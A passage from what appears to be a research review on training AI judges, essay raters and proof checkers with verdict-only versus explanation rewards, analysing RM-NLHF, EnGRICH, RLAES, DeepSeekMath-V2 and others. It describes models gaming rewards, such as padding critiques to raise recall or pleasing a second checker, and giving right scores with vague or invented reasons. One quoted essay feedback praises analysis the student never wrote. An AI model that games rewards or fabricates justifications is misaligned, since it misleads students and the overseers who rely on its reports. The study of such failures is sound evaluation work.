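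Gemini both wrote the references and graded the answers, which makes comparisons between different models doubtful. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of any model tested, at 5.6 per cent on HelpSteer3. Lai and colleagues accept that their check could reject a valid alternative reason, but they think this matters little in practice because other strong models, such as GPT-5, also had low rates. The before-and-after comparison is less exposed to this bias because the same grader assessed versions of the same judge.

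Lai and colleagues also link a judge's poor explanations to worse results when that judge is used to train a chatbot. RRM-32B, an existing judge trained on verdicts, was about as accurate on HelpSteer3 as the untrained Qwen3-14B (74.7 against 74.1 per cent), but its spurious correctness was higher (59.0 against 40.0 per cent). A chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B as its judge kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as the judge gave it rising rewards.

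### Adding a bonus for a good critique

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* introduces a method, RM-NLHF, with a gentler reward than those in the other two studies. The paper first compares judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2 per cent of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts. On maths problems, models very rarely reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, which fits the argument that a choice between two answers is easy to get right by chance.

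The researchers also looked for a reliable way to grade critiques automatically, using 49 examples they had labelled by hand. When asked directly whether a critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73 per cent of the time, GPT-5 mini 49 per cent and GPT-4o mini 27 per cent. When the models instead compared the critique's core arguments with those in a human critique, agreement rose to 92, 86 and 73 per cent. The sample is tiny, but the differences are large enough to suggest that a model grader needs something to compare a critique with.

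The RM-NLHF reward is based on the F1 overlap between the core arguments of the two critiques:

> wrong verdict: 0
>
> right verdict, overlap of 0.5 or less: 1
>
> right verdict, overlap above 0.5: 1 + λ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. Output in an invalid format gets −1. The researchers chose F1 because rewarding recall alone led to gaming. A judge can raise its recall by listing every complaint it can think of, but arguments that don't match lower its F1.

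If λ is 0.5 and only the grounded explanations earn the bonus, the advantages in our example of eight judgments are +0.96 for grounded judgments, +0.11 for vague ones and −1.61 for wrong ones. Unlike the product, this reward still slightly reinforces a vague explanation with a right verdict, but it always gives a right verdict a higher reward than a wrong one.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with and without the bonus. The paper reports an average accuracy over seven benchmarks of 64.8 per cent with the bonus and 61.6 per cent without it, but the seven scores listed for the judge with the bonus average 63.4 per cent. The gain is therefore about 1.9 percentage points rather than 3.2.

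The critiques differed more than the accuracies. On the same test set, the judge with the bonus used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, and the one without it used 1,633. Words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" were more common with the bonus, while "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" were more common without it. The praise words resemble the one-sided praise in the Qwen study. Both judges were trained, so the word counts can't show whether verdict-only training shrank the vocabulary or the bonus expanded it. They also can't show whether the harsher words were more accurate.

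A test of the critiques' usefulness is more persuasive. The researchers gave an editing model two candidate answers and a critique, and told it to make only the changes the critique called for. On HumanEval+, a set of coding problems, 82.3 per cent of the resulting programs passed the tests when the critiques came from the verdict-only judge, compared with 87.2 per cent when they came from the judge trained with the bonus. The difference was smaller on maths problems (67.0 against 68.4 per cent).

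Human critiques are expensive, so RM-NLHF trains another model to predict the bonus for comparisons without them. The predictor has to keep learning while the judge trains. When the researchers froze it, its accuracy gradually fell as the judge's critiques changed.

### Penalising critiques for what they get wrong

*EnGRICH* separates what a critique leaves out from what it gets wrong. One model reads the two answers and writes a list of up to five key points that a good critique should cover. It learned to do this from 12,000 comparisons with human critiques. Another model labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect, where "incorrect" means that the judge's critique addresses the point but says something that conflicts with it. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, then

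> precision = m ÷ (m + e)
>
> recall = m ÷ (m + u + e)
>
> Keypoint-F1 = 2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three of five points and leaves out the other two scores 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. If it gets one of those two wrong instead of leaving it out, it scores 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67.

The formula penalises a mistake more than an omission, but it can still encourage guessing. Suppose the judge has matched three points and is unsure about a fourth. A correct claim would raise its score from 0.75 to 0.89, and an incorrect one would lower it to 0.67. The judge therefore does better on average by making the claim whenever its chance of being right is above 37.5 per cent.

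If the judge's verdict is right, its reward is 1 plus a bonus of half its Keypoint-F1 score. As in RM-NLHF, it gets no bonus if the verdict is wrong. The judge also uses the lists of key points when all eight of its attempts at a comparison are wrong. It revises one attempt using the labels, without being told the right verdict, and learns from the revision if it is right.

Removing the bonus from a judge based on Gemma 3 12B lowered its agreement with human critiques from 19.36 to 14.96 on an F1 scale of 0 to 100. The share of right verdicts with an unreliable critique rose from 17.14 to 25.81 per cent. The agreement figure covers only comparisons that all the tested judges got right, so differences in which verdicts were right can't explain the drop. The version without the bonus still used guided revision, so it wasn't trained purely on verdicts. Since both versions were trained, the result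 shows that the bonus helped, but not that training without it made critiques worse than they were before.

The absolute numbers depend heavily on the measure. About 83 per cent of the full EnGRICH judge's right verdicts came with a critique that passed the reliability test, yet its agreement with human critiques was below 20 out of 100. The reliability test covers only decisive arguments. The agreement score covers every claim and falls with each one that the annotators didn't make, so a score of 19 doesn't mean that four fifths of the judge's claims were wrong.

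### Why the accuracy results disagree

The studies conflict on accuracy. *EnGRICH* includes a version of the Qwen team's method, and that version's average accuracy over seven benchmarks was slightly lower than that of verdict-only training.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Qwen team's product reward | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
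| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

*EnGRICH* trained the two judges on different amounts of data, whereas the Qwen team's own experiment used the same data for both. The product reward needs human reasons for every comparison, so *EnGRICH* trained that judge on the 12,000 comparisons that had them and the verdict-only judge on all 60,000. Each judge went through its data once. The table therefore shows that training on 12,000 comparisons with reasons made a judge about as accurate as training on 60,000 verdicts did, or slightly less accurate. It doesn't show that the product reward makes a judge less accurate when the data are the same.

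The weak result for RM-NLHF is harder to dismiss, because that judge used all 60,000 comparisons. It scored 0.3 points higher than verdict-only training with one model and 0.2 lower with the other, whereas the RM-NLHF paper reported a gain of about 1.9. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, which could explain some of the difference. Explanation rewards improved accuracy by about 4 to 6 points in the Qwen study but hardly at all in this replication of RM-NLHF, so developers can't count on a large gain.

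The evidence on mixing rewards is also inconsistent. RM-NLHF found that rewarding critiques on some comparisons and only verdicts on the rest was worse than rewarding only verdicts throughout. A similar variant of EnGRICH averaged 67.4 per cent with Gemma, the same as verdict-only training.

### Missing reasons and invented ones

None of these studies shows that verdict-only training leads judges to make things up more often. Human-reason recall measures the share of the annotators' points that the judge gave. Naming a fault the annotators didn't list doesn't change the score, whether the fault is real or invented.

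The product reward doesn't reliably discourage the judge from inventing faults either. In average precision, an unmatched reason lowers the value only if a matching reason comes after it. If the judge's first two reasons match two of four human points, the explanation reward is 0.5 whether the judge stops there or adds three invented faults.

We can't assume that the 98.7 per cent of reasons classed as evidence-grounded were true, because none of the seven flaw labels covers false claims about the answers. For example, a judge might claim that "A's loop in line 12 skips the last item, while B's does not". This reason is specific, comparative and easy to check, but if A has no such loop, it is a fabricated reference. A careful grader might notice the error anyway, but using the labels doesn't require checking for it.

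The checker that Lai and colleagues used rejects explanations that invent reasons, are vague or miss the decisive fault, and gives them all the same label, so the larger judge's increase from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent could come from any of these failures. EnGRICH's "incorrect" label comes closest to measuring false claims, but it covers only the points on the list, so it misses anything a judge invents beyond them.

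A vague explanation can also be false, even if it invents no quotation or event. In an example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a judge compares two accounts of the French Revolution, wrongly calls both factually correct, and prefers one for its better structure. The human annotator preferred the same account, but because the other contained historical errors.

Models also did most of the grading in all four studies. The human checks described above covered 93 lists of points and 49 critiques, and Lai and colleagues had people check 53 of Gemini's decisions. Gemini agreed well with the human checkers (an F1 of 0.90), but all 53 explanations came from the judge before training. A before-and-after comparison largely cancels out a grader's constant errors, but not errors that depend on style. For example, a grader that mistakes confident detail for evidence would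 overrate a judge that has learned to sound specific.

Checking each claim before and after training could show whether verdict-only training increases fabrication, but researchers should report the number of false claims as well as the rate. If 10 per cent of evidence-grounded reasons in the Qwen study had been false both before and after training, the number of false ones would still have fallen from about 9 to 5 in every 100 reasons overall, because the judge made fewer specific claims.

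## Raters trained to give numerical scores to essays and proofs

Score-only training can make a rater's explanations much worse, as it did for the essay rater that Jin and colleagues trained. We might expect the opposite, because an exact mark is harder to guess than the better of two answers, so the training could push a rater to read the text closely and explain its marks well.

### One essay rater, two rewards

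Jin and colleagues call their system RLAES and the explanations it writes "feedback". They started from Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters, and trained it on ASAP, a public collection of 12,978 essays by students in grades 7 to 10. The essays answer eight writing tasks, which are scored on scales ranging from 0–3 to 0–60. The rater reads the task, the marking criteria and the essay, then writes at least 100 words of feedback followed by a score. The training data contain no feedback on individual essays, so the rater had no examples of feedback to imitate.

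One copy of the model learned from a reward for the score alone, using GRPO with eight responses per essay:

> score reward = −|human score − rater's score| ÷ (0.1 × range of the scale)

The first task is scored from 2 to 12, a range of 10, so each mark of error lowers the reward by 1. A second copy got the same reward plus a feedback reward, the share of checklist items its feedback satisfied. Satisfying every item rather than none adds 1 to the reward, which offsets one mark of error on the first task. On a task scored from 0 to 3, it offsets less than a third of a mark, because each mark of error there lowers the reward by 3.3.

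GRPO usually penalizes a model for moving away from the starting model. Jin and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so nothing in training kept the score-only copy's feedback close to the starting model's. Developers who keep the penalty may see less drift.

### The checklist

The checklist has 166 yes-or-no items across the eight tasks. The first task has 21: seven on coverage, four on evidence, seven on faithfulness and three on safety. Coverage here means that the feedback addresses the qualities in the marking criteria, and evidence means that it points to particular places in the essay. Faithfulness, which is close to grounding, means that the feedback is true to the essay.

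A language model answers each item after reading the essay and the feedback. It is instructed to count a quotation, a paraphrase or a reference to a detail as evidence if a reader could find it in the essay, so "The essay has good details" doesn't count. Some items also require the feedback to explain why a passage supports the criticism or praise, and quoting the passage next to a judgment isn't enough. The model must answer no when in doubt. It must also ignore the score, so the checklist can't detect feedback that contradicts the score.

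To test the checklist, Jin and colleagues paired expert-revised feedback with the wrong essay, one with a neighbouring score. The average result fell from 0.969 to 0.379. Evidence fell from 0.939 to 0.108 and faithfulness from 0.994 to 0.318, so the checklist is clearly sensitive to grounding. But the mismatched feedback still satisfied more than a third of the items, since feedback can cover the right topics without being about the right text. A score of 0.4 is therefore barely better than what feedback on the wrong essay receives.

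A perfect score isn't a realistic standard either. Human markers' comments, taken from official ASAP materials, averaged only 0.694 even after the researchers removed the briefest and most generic ones. The comments scored lowest on coverage, at 0.463.

### Better scores and worse feedback

The published results come in two versions of the paper. Both show the same pattern, although the sizes differ.

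| Qwen3.5-9B | Checklist score | Checklist score, earlier version | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before essay training | 0.618 | 0.698 | – |
| Trained on scores only | 0.446 | 0.561 | 0.802 |
| Trained on scores and feedback | 0.679 | 0.840 | 0.803 |

Score-only training lowered the checklist score by 28 per cent in the later version and 20 per cent in the earlier one. The two trained copies were equally good at scoring, so QWK did not reveal the loss, just as verdict accuracy did not in the Qwen team's study of judges. The benefit of the feedback reward is less certain than the harm from leaving it out, because the gain over the starting model was 0.142 in the earlier version and 0.061 in the later one, and the reward came from the same checklist as the test.

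Human evaluators also preferred the untrained model's feedback to the score-only model's. They compared feedback on 240 essays, 30 from each task, using the *FeedEval* (2026) criteria of specificity, helpfulness and validity, and chose the untrained model's in 214 cases (89.17 per cent). This result is valuable because it doesn't depend on the checklist. However, the two evaluators were algorithm engineers, and teachers might have weighed a missed error or a discouraging tone differently.

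The earlier version also gives results by task, and score-only training lowered the checklist score on all eight. The drop was about 0.05 on the two tasks marked from 0 to 4, and 0.22 on a story-writing task marked from 0 to 24. If a longer scale protected explanations by making lucky guesses rarer, the drop should have been smaller on the story-writing task. But the tasks also differ in genre, essay length and checklist, so this doesn't refute the argument about guessing. The way the reward treats near misses may matter more than the number of levels. A rater that is one mark out on a scale of 0 to 24 loses very little reward, so it doesn't need an exact reading of the essay.

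### A rise before the fall

On the first task, Jin and colleagues measured the score-only copy at several points during training. Its QWK rose from 0.052 to above 0.83. Its checklist score rose from 0.640 to 0.702, then fell to 0.433.

They suggest that the model at first used its feedback to work out the score, so better feedback earned more reward. Once it learned to predict the score directly from the essay, the feedback no longer mattered and began to deteriorate. The first half of this explanation fits Wen and colleagues' theorem, and the second is the idle-text account.

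Another experiment supports the idle-text account. The researchers trained a copy that wrote only a score, and no feedback, during both training and testing. Its average QWK was 0.8036, compared with 0.8043 for the score-only copy that wrote feedback first. If the feedback had still been improving the scores by the end of training, removing it should have reduced accuracy. The result also counts against the private-scratchpad account.

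It isn't conclusive, because a model can use its feedback when it has some and learn another way to score when it doesn't. The surface-cue account remains possible for the same reason. A rater could write "strong voice" and score accordingly, or respond to the same quality in the essay without writing anything. Editing the trained rater's feedback and having it score again would help separate these possibilities.

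Feedback that has no effect on the reward could in principle drift in any direction, but it seems more likely to get worse than better. The starting model already wrote fairly specific feedback, there are many more ways to spoil such feedback than to improve it, and there was no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The curve covers one task, so we don't know whether feedback on the other seven also improved before it declined.

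### A feedback reward for one step in twenty

Checking the feedback at every training step is expensive, since a language model has to go through the checklist for every response. In the earlier version of the paper, training with the feedback reward always on took about 12 times as long as score-only training. Jin and colleagues therefore built a gate that switches the reward on when the feedback needs it:

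1. Training starts with the gate open, so the feedback reward counts.
2. The gate closes once the average checklist score for a batch of responses reaches a set threshold. From then on, only the score earns a reward.
3. At regular intervals, the system checks the feedback again and includes the feedback reward for that step.
4. If the average has fallen below the threshold, the gate stays open until the feedback recovers.

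The feedback reward was on for only 4.8 per cent of steps, and training took about twice as long as score-only training instead of 12 times as long.

So few steps may have been enough partly because of how GRPO calculates advantages. When all eight responses to an essay give exactly the right score, the score reward alone has no effect. If the gate is open and four of the responses satisfy 13 of the 21 items while the other four satisfy 9, the score rewards are still tied, so the advantages depend only on the feedback. Each of the better responses gets +1 and each of the others gets −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a small difference in feedback has a large effect when the scores agree. Ties become more common as the rater's scores improve, which is also when its feedback is most at risk.

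The gate's success is easier to explain if the feedback drifted slowly for lack of pressure to keep it good than if the score reward pushed hard towards bad feedback. A hard push should have undone the gains during the other 95 per cent of steps.

Jin and colleagues added the two rewards, whereas the Qwen team multiplied them because adding them produced judges whose verdicts contradicted their reasons. Jin and colleagues don't report whether their essay rater had the same problem. The feedback reward doesn't depend on the score, so a rater could earn it with accurate, detailed feedback that supports a different score from the one it gave.

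### How much of the loss is fabrication?

The checklist score combines several qualities, so the fall from 0.618 to 0.446 doesn't measure invented content alone. On the first task, the fall from 0.640 to 0.433 amounts to about 4.3 of the 21 items. The rater could have lost that many by covering fewer topics and citing fewer passages, without making any more false claims. It could also have lost them all on the seven faithfulness items.

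Jin and colleagues plot the four dimensions separately for this task, and the score-only copy ended below the feedback-rewarded copy on all four, including evidence and faithfulness. But they give starting and final values by dimension only for the feedback-rewarded copy, so we do not know how much evidence and faithfulness each contributed to the loss of quality without a feedback reward.

Even a faithfulness score would be hard to interpret. Some items are conditional, and feedback passes them automatically if the condition doesn't apply. For example, feedback that never mentions grammar and spelling errors could pass an item about them. Vagueness could therefore raise the score, but it could also lower it, because the judging model has to answer no when it can't confirm a claim.

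A published example shows that score-only feedback can contain fabricated references. A student had to explain why an author ends a story with a girl called Saeng vowing to retake the driving test she has failed. Feedback from the score-only copy describes the response as "nuanced and emotionally resonant" and praises its subtle critique of assimilation and its contrast between bitter melon and fast food. The response contains neither, and feedback from the feedback-rewarded copy lists the fast-food contrast as something the student missed. The score-only feedback also places Saeng's new home in Canada, then discusses assimilation in America.

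The feedback is full of detail, unlike "B is more detailed", the typical output of a judge that has drifted towards vagueness. But much of the detail comes from the story or from the model, and the feedback presents it as the student's achievement. A student who read it would learn that some words were misspelled and little else about how to improve.

On the same response, the untrained model tells the student to discuss the grandmother's remark that the hibiscus is "strong enough to survive the cold", but the mother makes that remark in the story. This error is about the story rather than the student's response, so it isn't a fabricated reference, though it could mislead the student just as badly. The untrained model does correctly point out that the student retells the plot without explaining the author's choice. One example can't show how often either model makes such errors, especially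 one the researchers chose to publish.

Even with the feedback reward, the score for accurate quotation rose only from 0.370 before training to 0.420 afterwards. The judging model is strict and may fail a quotation for a small slip, so this doesn't mean that 58 per cent of quotations were invented. In the published example, two of the models quote the student's "depress ful mood" with the space, while the score-only copy writes "depressful mood". A program that looks for exact matches would reject one of these spellings, though neither would mislead anyone.

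The reward gives the rater little reason to prioritize accurate quotation. All items have equal weight, so if accurate quotation is a single item on the first task, getting it right adds 1/21, or about 0.05, to the reward. Mentioning one more quality from the marking criteria can add as much. The evidence items may even lead to more misquotes, because a rater that quotes more often to satisfy them has more chances to make a mistake.

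### Checking whether reported defects exist

Invented errors are easier to study in mathematical proofs, because a reported gap is usually either there or not. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof checker that reads a problem and a proof, summarises any defects, and gives a score. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. A language model wrote the proofs for competition problems, and mathematical experts supplied the correct scores.

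At first, the researchers trained the checker with this reward:

> reward = format × (1 − |checker's score − expert score|)

The format term is 1 if the output contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues recognised that a checker could get full reward when checking a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the defects.

They responded by training a second checker to review the first one's reports. Experts rated a set of these reports, and the second checker learned to predict the ratings. It checks whether each reported defect exists in the proof and is described accurately. A report gets 0 if all its defects are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, or the report lists none, it gets 1, or 0.5 if some of its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit the defects.

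The new reward for the first checker multiplies everything together:

> reward = format × (1 − |checker's score − expert score|) × rating by the second checker

Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because of a fatal gap. If the second checker applies its rules correctly, the rewards are as follows.

| First checker's report | Reward for the score alone | Reward with the second checker |
|---|---|---|
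| Score 0, names the real gap | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, names the real gap and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, names only an invented gap | 1 | 0 |
| Score 0, names no gap | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score 1, names no gap | 0 | 0 |

After the change, the average rating of the reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. Ratings can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.85 means that 15 to 30 per cent of the reports had a fault, and an average of 0.96 means that 4 to 8 per cent did. The rate of invented defects may be lower, since the faults also include loose wording and ill-fitting scores.

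The lower rating is for a checker that had already had score-only training. Without a rating from before that training, we can't tell whether the score reward led the checker to invent more defects or merely failed to stop it from inventing them. Both ratings also came from the second checker, which the first had been trained to satisfy, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the second checker accepts. New ratings by experts would have been a better test.

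The second checker's rules are also deliberately one-sided. They ignore praise, deserved or not, and don't penalise a report for missing an error. Only the score reward pushes the first checker to find defects, and one real fatal gap is enough to justify a 0. Reporting another gap can't raise the reward, and halves it if the gap isn't real. The first checker therefore does best by reporting only the defects it is surest of. *EnGRICH* creates nearly the opposite incentive, since its formula can reward a judge for guessing at an uncertain point. The cautious checker may suit someone who wants to know whether a proof fails, but a student who has to repair the proof would want the full list.

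Shao and colleagues later used the second checker to replace human labels. The system writes several reports on each new proof, and the second checker reviews every report that claims a defect. A report counts if most of its reviews confirm it. The proof gets the lowest score that any report gave if enough confirmed reports support that score, and gets 1 if no report of a defect survives review. This procedure produced all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers say that quality checks showed the labels agreed well with expert judgment. Still, if the second checker is wrong about what counts as a gap, the error could now affect both the explanation reward and the scores.

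Proof checkers in general often give right scores with wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and configurations on 888 proofs in university-level mathematics. It measured how often they correctly accepted or rejected a proof, then how often they did so with reasons that agreed with those of experts, as judged by another language model that could see the experts' analysis. On invalid proofs, requiring agreement with the experts lowered average accuracy from about 57 to 45 per cent, so roughly a fifth of the correct rejections came with inadequate reasons. For GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, accuracy fell from 73.3 to 55.1 per cent. Accuracy on valid proofs hardly changed, presumably because a model that accepts a proof has no defects to describe.

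Those reasons may be incomplete as well as invented, since Kong and colleagues also compare the errors the model found with those in the experts' analysis. Their test penalises omissions that the DeepSeek rules allow. But it needs an expert analysis of every proof, while the DeepSeek checker can review a report on a proof that no expert has seen. Kong and colleagues also reward their own proof checker for agreeing with the experts' analysis, so that it learns more than whether to accept or reject a proof.

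### Rewards that never look at the essay

An explanation reward can also compare feedback with something other than the text being marked. *CEAES* (Li and Pan, 2025) describes a much smaller essay rater, with 142 million parameters, trained on the same ASAP essays. The rater is based on BART, a language model with one part that reads text and another that writes it. The score and the feedback both depend on the part that reads the essay, but a separate layer produces the score without using the feedback, so the feedback can't influence the score when an essay is marked.

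The model learns to write by imitating reference feedback from a larger language model, which saw the essay, the marking criteria and the correct score. Reinforcement learning then adds two rewards in alternate passes through the data. One improves the scores. The other rewards feedback that resembles the official description of the predicted score level, measured by cosine similarity:

> feedback reward = cos(feedback, description of the score level)

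This formula applies when the similarity is at least 0.4, and below that the model gets a small penalty. The formula doesn't include the essay, so a rater that copied the official description word for word would get the highest possible reward, whatever the student had written.

One of Li and Pan's published examples comes close to doing this. The top score level describes "a well-developed response that takes a clear and thoughtful position", with fluent and sophisticated transitions. The rater's feedback on an essay with the top score repeats these phrases almost word for word, and the only detail specific to the essay is its topic, computers and society. Li and Pan present this as good alignment with the marking criteria, but it is also a vague explanation. They warn that similarity rewards may lead to overly templated feedback.

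Jin and colleagues tested how well this kind of similarity detects feedback on the wrong essay. They used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts, as Li and Pan do to evaluate feedback. The correct feedback scored higher than the misplaced feedback in 40 of 78 pairs, no better than chance. The 166-item checklist got all 88 of its pairs right. The difference is unsurprising, since two essays with neighbouring scores have similar official descriptions and BERTScore doesn't take the essays themselves as input.

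Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, reward feedback for its similarity to a reference specific to each essay, which Gemini 3 wrote after seeing the human scores. One model writes the feedback and then the scores in a single response. On Chinese primary school essays, a measure the researchers call grounding was 0.60 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.74 after reinforcement learning with rewards for both feedback and scores. It reached 0.78 when a separate small model also supplied a rough estimate of the overall score.

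Half of that measure is the share of marking criteria that the feedback mentions, so a generic text that names every criterion would score at least 0.5. Another 30 per cent depends on whether the feedback supports its remarks with evidence from the essay, and the rest on how many sentences combine description, explanation and evaluation. An increase from 0.60 to 0.74 could therefore come entirely from better coverage. Yang and colleagues don't measure the feedback of a version trained by reinforcement learning on scores alone, so their results can't show the effect of the score reward by itself.

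CEAES comes a little closer to such a test because Li and Pan removed each reward in turn. In the table, Rouge-1 measures how many words the feedback shares with the reference feedback.

| Reinforcement learning in CEAES | QWK | Rouge-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 | 0.644 |
| Score reward only | 0.816 | 0.646 |
| Feedback reward only | 0.805 | 0.652 |
| Both | 0.821 | 0.654 |

Adding the score reward raised QWK by 0.010 and left the feedback's overlap with the references almost unchanged. However, the model was still trained to write the reference feedback in every pass through the data, including the passes that rewarded the score, so this wasn't score-only training. RLAES had no reference feedback, and nothing in the training of its score-only copy pushed the feedback to stay close to the essay.

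## Supervised fine-tuning on scores and on written explanations

Unlike most raters trained by reinforcement learning, a rater fine-tuned on scores alone writes no explanations during training. For a text *x* with human score *s\**, training minimises

> loss = −log π(s\* | x)

so the model practises going straight from the text to the score. It can still explain itself afterwards if someone asks, but nothing in training has kept that ability in shape. If the training data also contain a written explanation *r* after the score, the loss gains a term for each of its tokens:

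> loss = −log π(s\* | x) − Σ log π(next token of r | x, s\*, earlier tokens of r)

This second model learns to write explanations like those in the data, whether or not they are true of the texts they describe.

### Trained on answers, then asked for reasons

Three studies from 2024 fine-tuned language models mainly on answers or labels and then asked the models for reasons. The studies used question answering and classification tasks, not rating, and the models are now old, so the results are only indirect evidence about essay graders or judges.

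Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B on medical, common-sense or maths questions. The medical and common-sense data contained only answers. The maths data included worked steps, because training on answers alone had not improved accuracy. The researchers then had each model reason step by step and, adapting tests from Lanham and colleagues, cut the reasoning off after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the steps, replaced the later steps with dots, or paraphrased them.

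After fine-tuning on medical or common-sense answers, Llama 3 8B kept its answer more often when its reasoning was cut short, so the reasoning seems to have mattered less. Fine-tuning hardly changed the results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Lobo and colleagues suggest this is because larger models need smaller adjustments to learn a new task. But GPT-4's answers had depended little on most of its reasoning steps even before fine-tuning, which left less room for a decline.

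In the paraphrasing test, rewording the reasoning changed Llama's answers more often, on average, than before fine-tuning. If the answers had simply stopped depending on the reasoning, rewording it should have made no difference.

One published example shows how the content can change. The question describes a man with a painful eye who wears contact lenses, and offers five diagnoses. It also mentions a photograph, which the model could not see. Before fine-tuning, Llama made up an ulcer in the photograph that was typical of herpes simplex, argued for that diagnosis, and then contradicted itself by choosing herpes *zoster*. After fine-tuning, it repeated in step after step that the patient had pain or blurry vision and that this was serious. These statements are accurate, so a count of fabrications would show an improvement, even though the new explanation gives no reason to prefer one diagnosis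 over another.

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a different result with the same Llama model. They revealed the reasoning one step at a time and recorded the probability of the model's final answer after each step. Their score is the area above the curve of these probabilities. It is close to 0 if the probability is already high before any reasoning, and higher if the probability rises only as the steps appear. The table shows the score before training and after fine-tuning on a random set of questions and answers without reasoning.

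| Model and test | Before | After training on answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, algebra (AQuA) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, logic (LogiQA) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B, algebra | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, logic | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B, common misconceptions | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The margins of error are between 0.01 and 0.03, so the only fall, from 0.40 to 0.38, could be noise, but the rise from 0.41 to 0.65 is clearly real. On logic questions, training on answers therefore made Llama's reasoning more influential, whereas Lobo and colleagues found the opposite after training on medical and common-sense questions. The studies also differ in how they trained the model and scored the reasoning, so we can't attribute the disagreement to the subject matter alone. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is grounded.

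### Ten epochs of labels

Fayyaz and colleagues, whose models picked out the words that justified a label, also tracked three of those models over ten epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning on labels. To measure faithfulness, they masked the words a model had picked and counted how often its prediction changed. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Another was to identify a medical occupation from a short biography. The table gives the percentage of predictions that masking changed, before and after fine-tuning.

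| Task and model | Model's own words masked | Random words masked | Human-marked words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, Mistral 7B | 1.0 → 16.3 | 0.3 → 27.0 | 0.7 → 50.0 |
| Sentence pairs, Llama 2 7B | 1.3 → 33.0 | 1.3 → 26.7 | 1.0 → 50.0 |
| Sentence pairs, Llama 3 8B | 15.3 → 22.3 | 18.0 → 28.3 | 24.0 → 51.0 |
| Biographies, Mistral 7B | 19.3 → 8.9 | 5.5 → 2.7 | 44.0 → 14.2 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 7B | 20.6 → 14.2 | 15.9 → 5.3 | 50.5 → 20.4 |
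| Biographies, Llama 3 8B | 36.9 → 16.1 | 4.5 → 0.9 | 40.5 → 22.3 |

Measured faithfulness rose on the sentence pairs, where the models' initial accuracy was 31 to 38 per cent, about chance for three labels. It fell on the biographies, where initial accuracy was 83 to 90 per cent.

Low starting accuracy explains most of the rise. Before fine-tuning, both Llama models gave the same label to more than 80 per cent of the sentence pairs. For Mistral and Llama 2, masking the *entire* input changed none of the predictions, so no choice of words could have looked faithful. Fine-tuning made the predictions depend on the input, and then masking almost anything changed some of them. The column for random words shows this. After fine-tuning, masking the words that Mistral and Llama 3 had picked changed fewer predictions than masking random ones, which is hardly a sign of better explanations. (Llama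 3 is a partial exception to the account, since masking everything already changed 79 per cent of its predictions before training.)

The fall on the biographies doesn't show that the explanations got worse either. After training, masking the human-marked words also changed far fewer predictions, even though those words had stayed the same. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to use more clues in the rest of the text, so losing a few words mattered less.

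Another of their results is better evidence of erosion. After fine-tuning on the sentence pairs, each of the three models picked words that matched the human-marked ones less closely, by 1 to 13 points of token F1. But when the researchers identified influential words from the models' gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each word, the match improved by 2 to 11 points. The models apparently made decisions on more sensible grounds but became worse at stating them. The other tasks showed no consistent decline.

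In *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on scores without explanations and used it as a baseline for the accuracy of their other judges. A direct test on raters would need a model like this as one of its models. Asking it for explanations and checking them against the rated answers would have addressed the question much more directly than any of the three studies above.

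### Copying a larger model's explanations

Human-written explanations are expensive, so researchers usually have a larger language model, the *teacher*, write explanations and train a smaller model to imitate them. This is called *distillation*. The smaller model is usually called the "student", but here it is called the "small rater" to avoid confusion with the students whose work it marks.

*Distilling ChatGPT for Explainable Automated Student Answer Assessment* (2023) introduced an early system of this kind, AERA. ChatGPT scored short science and biology answers from American schools and explained each score in a sentence or two, usually quoting the student. A much smaller model, Long T5, then learned to produce both the score and the explanation. The researchers assumed that an explanation supported its score if the score was right, and did not check the training explanations against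 the answers one by one.

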